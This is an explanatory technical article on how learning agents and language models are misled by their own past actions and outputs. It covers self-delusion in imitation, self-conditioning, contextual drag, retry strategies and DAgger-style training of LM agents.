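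The argument applies to language models because they learn from text by people who knew things the models cannot see. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that is asked who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess becomes part of the context. In the training data, someone who named an author had usually seen the paper, so the model continues as if Maxwell were known to be the author. If it had treated the name as its own guess, it would have learned nothing new from it. The calculation gives the direction of this error, but only experiments can measure its size in a real language model.

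### Training with the right error signals

Ortega and colleagues propose a repair that needs an expert present during training. In the prize-or-frog game, the model first gives its probabilities for the expert's choice, then uses them to pick a box itself. The expert, who knows where the prize is, names the box they would have opened. The first error signal measures how much probability the model gave to the expert's box, whichever box the model picked. This is called counterfactual teaching because the expert never carries out the action. The expert's answer is used only for this signal, and the game continues from the model's own choice. The model then predicts what is in the box it picked, and the second error signal, called factual teaching, compares that prediction with the real contents.

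In these training games, the model's choice is unrelated to where the prize is, so the boxes it opens hold a prize half the time, and the second signal trains it to predict 0.5. Ortega and colleagues proved that training on both signals makes the model treat all past actions as interventions, provided it is flexible enough to represent such predictions.

A conversation is harder because the same word is an observation when the user writes it and an action when the model writes it, and the model has to learn what follows in each case. A history of three yes-or-no symbols has 8 possible forms if we ignore who wrote each symbol, and 64 if either party may have written each one. A log that omits who wrote each line lacks the information the model needs to tell actions from observations.

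Recordings of an expert are not enough for this method. If the expert in a recording opened box 2 and the model picks box 1, the recording does not show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording in which the expert opened box 1 would not help, since the prize was probably in box 1 in that game. Adding more recordings would not solve the problem either. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem and argued that any solution needs assumptions about the hidden facts. A later survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), describes one such approach, which explicitly models hidden influences on human drivers.

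Douglas and colleagues show that an agent doesn't need the expert if it can act and see real results. They retrain the model on its own actions and the outcomes that followed. The hidden fact must vary independently of the model's choice, as it does when someone shuffles the boxes before each game. Retraining then teaches the model how often its own choices succeed.

They measure delusion by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. This is the sum of q × ln(q/p) over all outcomes, where q is the model's probability for an outcome and p is the correct one. The divergence is zero when the two agree. It is 0.37 for the model that expects a prize with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5.

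One experiment tested retraining on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five had a new one each time. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so the lock always opened once they had finished flipping switches. A small model trained on their games flipped switches and then predicted success with near certainty. Its delusion score was 1.39, about what a model would score if it predicted certain success when its real chance was one in four. After further training on its own games, the score fell to 0.18. But the share of games in which it found the correct code rose only slightly, from 16.3% to 17.1%, so retraining had mainly made its forecasts more accurate. Training on the experts' games was still useful, since a model that learned from random play alone succeeded in only 0.05% of games.

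Douglas and colleagues identify a related error about the agent's own future actions. In a three-round card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each round. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round gives a 50% chance of winning whatever follows, and anything else loses. A model trained on random players learns that only a third of winners began with a diamond, because most players who began with one chose a heart later and lost. Asked to play like a winner, the model usually starts with a heart, although after a diamond it would have chosen two more and won. If it retrains repeatedly on its own winning games, the chance that it opens with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5.

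In tic-tac-toe, two rounds of retraining raised such a model's average score against a random opponent from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first, counting a draw as half a win. Douglas and colleagues proved that retraining removes both errors in simple, finite games, although the second disappears only in the limit of many rounds. They did not test full-scale language models.

### When plain imitation is safe

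Conditioning on its own action does no harm if the model can see everything that guided the expert. If the prize box is labeled, the model already knows where the prize is, so its choice cannot change that belief. Ortega and colleagues add that the effect is small if the observations nearly reveal the hidden fact. Suppose a clue puts the probability of box 1 at 0.99. If the model then opens box 1 and conditions on that action, the probability rises only to 0.999.

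A system can still imitate badly even when it can see the relevant information. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes an imitator that sees both the road and the brake light on the dashboard. The light is on whenever the driver has just braked, so the imitator may learn to brake in response to the light. This is called causal confusion. Choosing better inputs may fix it, since the road is in view. No choice of inputs would help in the prize-or-frog game, because the recorded observations do not reveal the prize's location in advance.

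### How animals discount their own movements

Animals have to separate the sensations they cause from those with outside causes. *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing* (Wilkins and Stathis, 2023) recounts an experiment by the biologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt, who published their theory in 1950. They studied flies inside a cylinder painted with vertical stripes. When the cylinder rotates, a fly turns its body to compensate. When the fly turns of its own accord in a still cylinder, the stripes cross its eyes in much the same way, but it does not correct. If a fly's head is rotated 180 degrees, so that its eyes swap places, it overcompensates and begins to spin when it moves in the still cylinder.

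Von Holst called self-caused sensation reafference and externally caused sensation exafference. In the later version of the theory, the nervous system keeps a copy of each motor command, called an efference copy. A forward model uses this copy to predict the sensation the movement will cause. The nervous system treats any difference between the predicted and actual sensation as externally caused. Rotating the fly's head reverses the stripes' apparent motion but not the prediction, so the correction goes in the wrong direction.

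Ortega and colleagues compare their rule to the way a fly discounts the sensation its own movement causes, a mechanism that may also explain why people can't tickle themselves. In both cases the system needs to know which events it produced. Unlike the fly, however, the model in the prize-or-frog game should discount only its action, the choice of box, and still learn from what it finds inside.

The copy can also miss some self-caused sensations. The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz noted that the world seems to move when you press gently on your eye with a finger, but not when your eye muscles move the eye, even though you cause the eye's movement in both cases.

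An agent that has only ever experienced a mixture of the two kinds of sensation needs some way to separate them. Wilkins and Stathis have it do nothing some of the time. The average effect of an action a in a situation x is then

effect of a = average next observation after a in x − average next observation after doing nothing in x

A neural network learns to predict the total change from the current observation and the action. Its prediction for doing nothing is the external part of the change. Subtracting that from its prediction for the chosen action gives the agent's part. In a video game where a chicken crosses a road, the method separated the chicken's movement from the traffic. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, it correctly classified gravity as external. A walking robot in an earlier study had learned on flat ground and included gravity in its model of its own effects, so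 Wilkins and Stathis expect that it would lose its balance on Mars.

The hardest test put the agent on a rotating platform in a three-dimensional scene. When the agent and platform turned in opposite directions, their effects on the view largely cancelled, but the method still estimated each effect. The researchers made this easier by letting the platform's colour indicate which way it would turn next.

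The method needs an action that truly does nothing, and it covers only effects on the next observation. It also assumes that an action's effect in a given situation stays the same over time, which is false for a robot whose motors wear out as it runs. The agent's choices must depend only on what it currently observes. Records of a better-informed expert's actions violate this condition, so an agent using this method should gather the data itself.

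### When one's own choice is real evidence

The factor P(a | θ) drops out because the model's choice has no connection with the prize. Suppose instead that a faint scratch on the prize box influences the model's choice without entering its record, so that the model opens the prize box 60% of the time. When it opens box 1, it should raise its belief that the prize is there to 0.6. Staying at 0.5 would ignore evidence, and 0.9 would be right if the expert had made the choice. The correct factor is the agent's own chance of choosing each box, given where the prize is. Swamy and colleagues point out that an agent whose choices depend only on its recorded history can learn nothing more about the hidden fact from those choices.

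An agent's choice may also share a cause with another agent's choice. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, which the philosopher David Lewis discussed in 1979, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues use payoffs of 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

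Causal decision theory, which Lewis, Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed, compares only what each action would cause. The agent's choice does not cause the copy's choice, and defecting scores one point more whatever the copy does, so the theory recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory, associated with Richard Jeffrey and more recently Arif Ahmed, recommends the action that would be the best news for the agent to learn it had taken. If the other player makes the same choice with probability q, the expected payoff is 2q from cooperating and 3 − 2q from defecting. Cooperating is better when q is above 0.75, so the theory recommends cooperating with an exact copy, for which q is 1.

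Both sides can agree that the choice is evidence about the copy, but they disagree about whether to count this evidence when choosing. A defender of the causal view can say that cooperating gives the agent good news about the copy without changing the copy. A defender of the evidential view can reply that agents who count the evidence get 2 points each, while agents who follow the causal view get 1.

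Meulemans and colleagues developed the evidential view for agents that predict themselves. Such an agent considers many possible universes, each containing the agent and its surroundings. When it acts, it gives more weight to universes in which it was likely to act that way. They proved that this reweighting can change the agent's predictions about its surroundings only if its initial beliefs about itself and its surroundings are not independent.

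A preference for simple explanations creates such a belief, because a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs. The researchers proved that the Solomonoff prior, a mathematical form of this preference, always links the two programs. They chose the evidential approach partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions.

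An agent of this kind could still start with the wrong link, for instance by assuming that it chooses boxes as well as the expert does. Experience can correct this if the agent also considers the possibility that it chooses at random. After ten games with five prizes and five frogs, the evidence favours random choice over the expert's 90% by about 165 to 1, and from then on choosing a box will hardly change the agent's belief about what is inside. Meulemans and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for idealised agents whose hypotheses include the true universe, with the agents themselves in it. The result covers only predictions about actions the agent actually takes, so an agent that never cooperates may remain wrong about what would happen if it did.

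Meulemans and colleagues note that AI systems built from the same base model may share a cause in this way. If two copies receive the same question, one copy's answer can be good evidence of what the other will answer. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is correct, because both copies may make the same mistake for the same reason.

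## When a language model reads its own earlier mistakes

A language model's context includes its own earlier output, so an arithmetic slip in its third reply becomes part of the input to every later reply. The model learned to write by predicting how existing texts continue, and a text that already contains several mistakes is likely to contain more. A model that continues such a text in the most likely way will add further mistakes.

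In the prize-or-frog game, the model went wrong by treating a choice it had made as more reliable than it was. But a model's earlier answers can influence it even if it doesn't treat them as reliable. It may produce new answers of the same quality as the earlier ones.

### Constant and rising error rates

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, whatever happened before. Its chance of completing t steps without an error is p^t, which for p = 0.99 and 100 steps is 37%. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is

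H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with a per-step accuracy of p = 0.99 has an even chance of completing a task of H = 69 steps. At p = 0.999, H rises to 693 steps, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points in per-step accuracy lets the model handle a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derived this formula and tested its assumption that p stays constant. They found that a model is more likely to make a mistake when the context contains its earlier mistakes, an effect they call self-conditioning. Suppose the error rate starts at 1% and each error adds one percentage point. After 300 steps, the model will have made about 19 errors on average, compared with 3 at a constant 1%.

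Self-conditioning doesn't change the chance of making no errors, because it raises the error rate only after the first error. It therefore does the most harm in work that could survive a single error, such as a long program in which someone could fix one bug.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues chose a task that requires neither planning nor outside knowledge. The context contains 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds that number to a running total and reports the new total. A turn counts as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

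Most of the models handled the first word almost perfectly. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

This decline might have come from the growing length of the context rather than the mistakes in it. To find out, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Any loss of accuracy after an error-free history would be due to length, and any further loss as the share of wrong replies rose, to the mistakes.

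Both the length of the history and the errors in it affected accuracy. Larger models handled length better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong replies increased, so greater size had not removed self-conditioning.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier reply was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training rewards correct answers rather than likely text. They also note that the software removes old reasoning from the context, and that the models' new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Gemma 3 models without this training still did worse after a history with more errors, even when prompted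 to think step by step.

The researchers also read descriptions of failed runs from three standard agent tests and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. This is a loose estimate, since an agent may also repeat a mistake because the task is too hard for it.

### Wrong drafts of hard problems

People often have a language model write a draft, check it and write a better version. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the draft is wrong in *Contextual Drag*. They gave 11 reasoning models problems from eight sets covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and a number puzzle. Each model attempted the problems with no draft, and then with one or two wrong drafts in the context. They told the model to check each draft step by step, give a verdict and write a correct solution.

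Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points, an effect the researchers call contextual drag. The drop varied greatly. With one wrong draft, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 17.5% on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, while GPT-5 fell only from 88.8% to 88.1%. This set contained only ten problems, with 16 attempts at each. On 13 problems from the 2025 competition, GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7%.

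For each set, Cheng and colleagues took the drafts from three "anchor" models, the best performers among those with public parameters. GPT-OSS-20B was never an anchor, so its drop shows the effect of other models' mistakes. In a separate experiment, GPT-OSS-20B received its own previous answer as the draft in each round, and its accuracy gradually declined. When it answered several times independently and the most common answer was chosen, accuracy rose.

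Part of the large drop came from the instruction to check the draft. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS-20B scored 41.3% on the ten AIME problems, recovering about 24 of the 34 lost points. The instruction had the opposite effect on Nemotron-32B, which scored 49.4% with it and 39.4% without it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. An engineer who adds a checking step should therefore measure its effect on the model being used.

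The number puzzle, the Game of 24, made it possible to measure how closely a new answer followed the draft. A player combines four whole numbers by arithmetic to make 24. An expression can be drawn as a tree, with the operations at the branching points and the numbers at the ends. The tree edit distance between two expressions is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn one tree into the other. For example, (8 − 4) × (7 + 1) makes 32, and changing the plus to a minus gives a correct answer at a distance of one. Answers written after reading a wrong draft were closer to that draft than answers written without it. A small distance indicates that the model is reusing the draft's structure, although the answer can still be correct, as in the example.

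Telling models that the draft was wrong did not reliably help. On the AIME problems, GPT-OSS-20B still scored 17.5% when the prompt repeatedly labelled the draft incorrect. The label lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 43.8% to 25%. It raised Nemotron-32B's from 67.5% to 76.9%, but that was still below the 83.8% it scored with no draft. On general-knowledge questions, five of the six models did better with a wrong draft labelled incorrect than with no draft, perhaps because the label let them rule out one of the options.

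Even when GPT-OSS-20B correctly judged the AIME draft to be wrong, it went on to solve the problem only 28.5% of the time. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, similarly concludes that self-correction without an outside signal does not reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse.

### Why reasoning helped in one test and not the other

Reasoning removed the effect of earlier mistakes in the running-sum experiment, but the models that showed contextual drag were all reasoning models. The choice of models does not explain the difference, because both studies tested Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on. In the contextual drag study, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on AIME problems fell from 65% to 41.3% when it read a wrong draft solution.

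The tests differed in what the model had to read. In the running-sum task, the earlier mistakes were bare totals, and all the words and their numbers were still in the context, so a model could ignore its old answers and add everything up again. Cheng and colleagues gave the model a full worked solution to the problem it was solving and prompted it to go through that solution. A draft can also suggest a bad approach more easily for a competition problem than for a sum.

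Both findings can therefore hold if reasoning protects a model when the reasoning starts from the original inputs, but not when it starts from the mistake. This explanation is plausible but not established. A direct test would insert wrong additions, with their steps written out, into the running-sum task and ask a reasoning model to check them.

### Repeated mistakes and loops

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) placed wrong answers in conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 43 geometry problems, accuracy dropped by 37% on average when the wrong answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and by 39% when the user suggested it. They call this drop in accuracy pigeonholing, and use the same term for a related effect, where a model that has seen one answer stops producing alternatives.

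Repetition makes the problem worse. In three small models, one wrong reply in the context lowered accuracy by 10% to 42%, and five lowered it by 24% to 62%. The researchers also gave seven small models GPQA questions with four options, after a history that repeated one randomly chosen wrong option ten times. When these models answered incorrectly, they picked the repeated option 75% to 99% of the time, compared with a third if their errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options. Their answers also varied less from one attempt to the next, so someone who took consistency as a sign of confidence would trust them more when they were less reliable.

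An agent can get stuck in this way even when it receives an error message. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied tool calls, the text a model writes to request a tool, in very small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Among four candidate calls, the probability of choosing the one that had just failed rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 once the context contained the call and its error message. Most of this effect remained when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message. The text of the call itself accounted for 83% of the effect, so a clearer error message would help little. Instructing the model not to repeat the call did not reduce repetition either.

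Deleting the failed call and trying again led to even more repetition, because it restored the context that had produced the call. A model that always chooses the most likely output will make the same call again when given the same context. To avoid repetition, the context after a failure has to differ from the context before it, without containing the failed call word for word.

*DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as an agent repeating an earlier action and receiving the same observation. Across six models, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. Difficult tasks probably cause both loops and failures, so removing the loops might not close the whole gap.

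### When the mistake is also outside the context

If an agent enters a wrong value in a database, removing the mistake from its context doesn't correct the database. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested the consequences with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. The task was to fill in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by querying tools. They saved 319 situations in which another model had entered a wrong value. They then edited the history, let one of the two models continue, and counted how many of the next few unfinished or wrong entries it got right.

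With the original history, the models got 50% of these entries right. When the researchers altered the history to falsely show the correct value being entered, this fell to 44%. With a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value, the models got 66% right, compared with 51% with an empty note of the same length. Most of the gain came from supplying the value. A note that only flagged the mistake had no clear effect.

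The false history may do harm by making unfinished work look finished. That would explain why the models left the wrong entry alone, but more of the loss was in other entries, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that. Because the histories came from other models, the experiment also doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 are more affected by their own mistakes than by another model's.

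A second experiment used everyday applications such as email. When a change to a database had not taken effect, recording it as successful rather than failed lowered task success from 45% to 28%. When the change had taken effect, recording it as successful raised task success from 38% to 49%. Task success was higher when the history was accurate, and a tidier history may be less accurate.

Feedback from outside the context can make up for poor self-checking. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), coding agents often miss their own mistakes but recover because their environment gives them detailed feedback. Agents that operate a computer through its screen notice their mistakes but stay stuck, because they get no such feedback.

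### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on whether the earlier attempt contains anything worth keeping. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied restarts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. A small model monitored each run and triggered an alarm when the run looked likely to fail. The agent then started again with an empty history, though in some tests it could inspect and reuse the code edits from the abandoned run.

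| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh restart, nothing kept | Qwen3.6-27B: 66.6% to 66.8% of software problems solved (Wang and colleagues) | Useful edits are lost |
| Fresh restart, old edits available | Qwen3.6-27B: 66.6% to 71.8% (Wang and colleagues) | With fewer alarms, gains of 3 to 4 points for 20.5% to 36.9% more text processed |
| Filtering the draft | GPT-OSS-20B: 26.7% to 43.7% on GPQA, 42.3% to 45.8% on one mathematics set (Cheng and colleagues) | At least twice the computation |
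| Independent answers and a vote | GPT-OSS-20B: rising accuracy, where refinement lowered it (Cheng and colleagues); Gemma 3 12B: little gain on running sums (Sinha and colleagues) | A full attempt for every vote |
| Training the model to start afresh | GPT-OSS-20B: 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024, 18.8% to 20.7% on AIME 2025 (Cheng and colleagues) | Training, and poorer use of correct drafts |
| Describing a failed call instead of quoting it | 76% of the added tendency to repeat it removed (Gumaan) | No extra output, but tested only on very small models |

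Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, gives a formula for the benefit of a fresh restart. Let p₀ be the chance of success with a clean context and p₁ the chance when a failed attempt is still in the context. The chance of succeeding within K attempts is then

1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

If p₀ is 0.5 and p₁ is 0.2, at least one of three attempts succeeds 68% of the time. Clearing the context before each attempt would raise this to 88%. The formula assumes that every problem is equally hard, which exaggerates the benefit of retrying. Yang cites a coding agent that solved 33.2% of problems on its first attempt and 49.5% within five fresh attempts. If the problems were equally hard, it would have solved 86.7% within five.

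This may be one reason why restarting without keeping anything from the old run gained so little in the software test. Another is that the monitor was set to stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. Wang and colleagues passed on the old edits rather than a written summary because new runs given summaries tended to return to the old reasoning. A restart also doesn't undo changes to files and databases, so the new run needs an accurate account of them.

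A milder alternative is to keep only the most recent turns in the context. This improved accuracy on running sums, where the model needs only the latest total and the list of words. In other tasks, it may remove information the agent will need later.

To filter a draft, Cheng and colleagues had the model write a plan without seeing the draft, then keep only the draft's steps that were correct and fitted the plan. The table compares this with an unfiltered draft and no instruction to check it, since the filtered version had no such instruction either. GPT-OSS-20B scored 47% on GPQA with no draft, more than with a filtered one. If a draft is known to be worthless, discarding it works better and takes less computation. Filtering makes more sense when a wrong draft may contain good steps. Nemotron-32B scored 92% on the mathematics set with a filtered draft, compared with 80.4% without one.

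To keep answers independent, each should start from a context that contains no earlier answer, even a correct one. Nam and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt one coding problem 50 times, and it wrote 13 different programs. When the context already contained one correct solution repeated five times, it wrote the same program in all 50 attempts. The study measured variety, not voting, but 50 copies of one program give a vote no more information than a single answer. Voting also cannot correct a mistake that most of the answers share.

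Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh, using examples in which a model finds an error in the draft and then solves the problem without returning to it. They also included correct drafts so that the model would not learn to ignore every draft. On both AIME sets, however, the untrained model did better when the prompt left out the instruction to check the draft, scoring 41.3% and 46.6%. Changing the prompt takes much less work than training and is worth trying first.

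Other kinds of training have also had partial success. *DeLoop* trained an agent on states it had reached itself, using its own loops as examples of what to avoid. This cut looping in Qwen3-8B from 57.3% to 6.1%. Nam and colleagues trained small models on conversations containing artificial mistakes. The models became much better at ignoring wrong answers placed in the context, but often got no better at correcting their own mistakes over several live attempts.

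## Training a learner on the situations it brings about

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert, such as a human driver or a more capable program. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, engineers record the situations an expert meets and the actions it takes, then train the policy to predict the action from the situation. The recorded situations come from the expert's induced distribution, but the policy will face situations from its own. These may include trouble that a good expert rarely gets into, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from it.

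*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives two examples of this from video games. One policy learned to steer a kart by imitating a human's recorded laps, but it kept falling off the track. Recording more laps did not help because they were all much alike. Another policy learned to play Super Mario Bros. and often got stuck against obstacles. The expert it imitated always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the recordings never showed what to do right next to one.

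### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the policy's average chance of departing from the expert's action in the situations the expert meets. Until its first mistake, the policy meets the same situations as the expert, so its chance of making any mistake during the task is at most Tε. After a mistake, it may be somewhere the recordings do not cover. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, and there are at most T of those. Therefore

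extra cost ≤ Tε × T = T²ε

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1% per step, the policy has at most a 10% chance of going wrong. If it does go wrong, it makes at most 100 mistakes, so on average it makes at most 10.

Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which errors really do build up in this way. A program predicts a sequence, using each output as the input for the next, and the expected number of mistakes is

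T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

This gives about 4.7 mistakes for the same 100 steps. The formula fits a series of yes-or-no outputs in which one mistake makes every later output wrong until a second mistake flips them back. The result is about half the bound because the first mistake, if there is one, comes midway through the sequence on average.

The extra cost is much smaller if the expert could recover easily. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards. Imagine that the policy runs the first few steps of a task and the expert finishes it. Moving the handover one step later makes a difference only if the policy errs at that step, and the error then adds at most u. It takes T such moves to get from a run by the expert alone to a run by the policy alone, so

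extra cost ≤ u × T × ε′

where ε′ is the policy's error rate in the situations it brings about itself. If u is 1 and ε′ is 0.1%, the bound for 100 steps is 0.1 mistakes.

Behaviour cloning lowers ε, but the linear bound needs a low ε′ and a low u. If a single wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, as when a car drives over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the linear bound is then no better than the quadratic one.

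*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) divides a policy's error in the situations it brings about into its error in the expert's situations and the increase due to covariate shift. This helps in choosing a fix. A policy that already does badly in the expert's situations needs more data of any kind or a more flexible model, while one that does badly only in its own situations needs examples from those situations. Measuring the error in the policy's own situations, ε′, takes some work because someone has to say what the expert would have done in situations the expert never met.

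### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, that collects those answers and trains on them. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record every situation it reaches. In the first round, the expert usually acts instead.
2. Ask the expert what it would do in each of these situations.
3. Add the situations and the expert's answers to the data from all earlier rounds.
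4. Train a new policy on the whole collection.

During training, a run follows the policy's own actions rather than the expert's answers, as in the counterfactual teaching of the prize-or-frog game. The run therefore continues into the situations that the policy's mistakes lead to, where the expert's next answer shows how to recover. After the last round, the engineers keep the policy that performs best in validation runs.

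The first few policies may be so poor that they spend most of their time in situations a better policy would never reach. DAgger can therefore let the expert take a random share of the actions. The expert still labels every situation, including those where the learner acted. The expert's share of the actions might halve each round. It has to approach zero, because even a small share changes which situations a long run reaches. If the expert has a 1% chance of acting at each step of a 100-step task, it will act at least once in about 63% of runs.

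### The no-regret argument

Each new policy can reach new situations and fail in them, so it isn't obvious that the process ever catches up. Ross and colleagues proved that it does under certain conditions, using a result from online learning. In online learning, a learner commits to a policy in each round and then sees that round's data. Let πᵢ be the policy that runs in round i, and let Lᵢ(π) be the average loss of a policy π in the situations from that round. The learner's regret is

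regret = average of Lᵢ(πᵢ) − lowest average of Lᵢ(π) that any single policy π achieves

The second term is the score of the best policy chosen with hindsight. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. Training on all the data so far, as DAgger does, is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as steeply as some parabola.

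In DAgger, πᵢ brought about the situations in round i, so Lᵢ(πᵢ) is its loss in its own situations. At least one of the policies must do as well as their average. For that policy,

loss in its own situations ≤ best average loss with hindsight + regret

If the loss is never smaller than the chance of a mistake, the right-hand side can replace ε′ in the linear bound. The number of rounds needed to make the regret negligible grows roughly in proportion to u × T.

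The proof does not apply to most neural networks, because their losses are not convex. The guarantee it gives is also weak unless one policy does well in all the situations collected.

### The first experiments

In the kart game, each round added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off the track. With an earlier method that switched at random among several policies, it still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

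The expert for the Mario game was a planning program that could see the game's internal state. Stages averaged about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The DAgger policy covered 2,980 units when the expert acted only in the first round and 3,030 when the expert's share of the actions halved each round. The expert's occasional actions freed Mario from obstacles, which may have made the data more varied. Getting stuck in early rounds gave the policy the examples it needed to free itself later.

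The third test was reading handwritten words one letter at a time, with the previous guess as a clue to the next letter. A program that ignored the previous letter got 82% of letters right. A policy trained with the correct previous letter always supplied got 83.6%, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. There was less to gain here than in the games, since a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input.

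### Language-model agents

A language-model agent that learns from a stronger model's recorded sessions has the same problem as the kart, and its mistakes also stay in its context. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the shift on software problems. They represented the content of each session's history as a list of numbers, then compared the learner's histories with the expert's turn by turn. The distance between them dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly, even though the learners had trained on the expert's sessions.

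In their remedy, the learner starts a task, and the expert takes over at a random turn within the first 30 and finishes the task. The researchers kept only sessions whose final code passed the tests, and trained only on the expert's turns. A model with 32 billion parameters solved 36.0% of SWE-bench Verified when trained on 3,000 full expert sessions, and 40.0% when trained instead on 2,000 full sessions and 961 of these corrected sessions. The difference is 20 problems out of 500, so luck may account for some of it.

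What the model was trained to copy from these sessions mattered about as much as the sessions themselves. When the researchers also trained it on the learner's turns, it solved 31.8%, barely up from 31.2% before training. When they left in sessions where the agent kept repeating an action or kept reading files, it solved 36.4%. On a related benchmark, a smaller model trained with the repetitive sessions fell from 13.3% to 11%. The repetitive sessions had all passed the tests, because an agent stuck in a loop can still eventually solve an easy problem.

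Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original method. At each turn, either the learner or the expert was chosen at random to act, and the expert labelled every turn. They compared this with on-policy distillation, in which the learner acts alone and training moves its probability for each piece of text towards the expert's. Distillation needs the expert's probabilities, which companies often keep private, while DAgger needs only the expert's answers.

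| Training method | Who acts while collecting data | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | No one | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Copying full sessions | Expert | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | Learner | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Expert finishes the learner's session | Learner, then expert | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style mixture | Either, at random each turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

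The scores cover the 466 SWE-bench Verified problems that the researchers could run. They are useful for comparing training methods, but the larger Qwen3.6-27B scored more than twice as high in the restart experiments. Li and colleagues think distillation did worse because an untrained learner soon goes wrong, so the expert ends up commenting on sessions that are already hopeless.

They also tested whether covariate shift explained the results. In sessions run by the 4-billion-parameter learner, they measured the KL divergence between its probabilities and the expert's. Training on the expert's full sessions first lowered the divergence from 0.27 to 0.10, but with more training it rose to about 0.126. It stayed near 0.10 for both methods that mixed the learner's actions with the expert's. This is good evidence for covariate shift, since more training on the expert's situations made the learner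 match the expert less closely in its own.

However, the expert's share of the turns fell only from 100% to 60%. At 60%, the chance that the learner acts alone for ten turns in a row is about 1 in 10,000. The data therefore included the learner's individual mistakes but almost none of the situations it would reach after acting alone for many turns. DAgger's guarantee does not apply when the expert's share is this high, and Lauffer and colleagues note that nobody has shown it holds for their method.

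### What expert labels cost

When the expert is a commercial model, every label costs money. Ye, Blanchet, Bayati and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, counted everything the expert produced, including sessions a filter later discarded. An expert that takes over partway through a session must first read the whole history. Providers typically charge about a tenth of the normal input price for text the model has just read, and four to five times the normal input price for text it writes.

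Suppose the history is 20,000 tokens (short pieces of text) long, and each turn adds 500 tokens of the expert's writing and 500 of tool output. If reading a new token takes 1 unit of compute and writing one takes 5, the first expert turn takes 22,500 units, but the next two take only about 5,500 each. Three turns in a row therefore take about 1.5 times as much compute as one.

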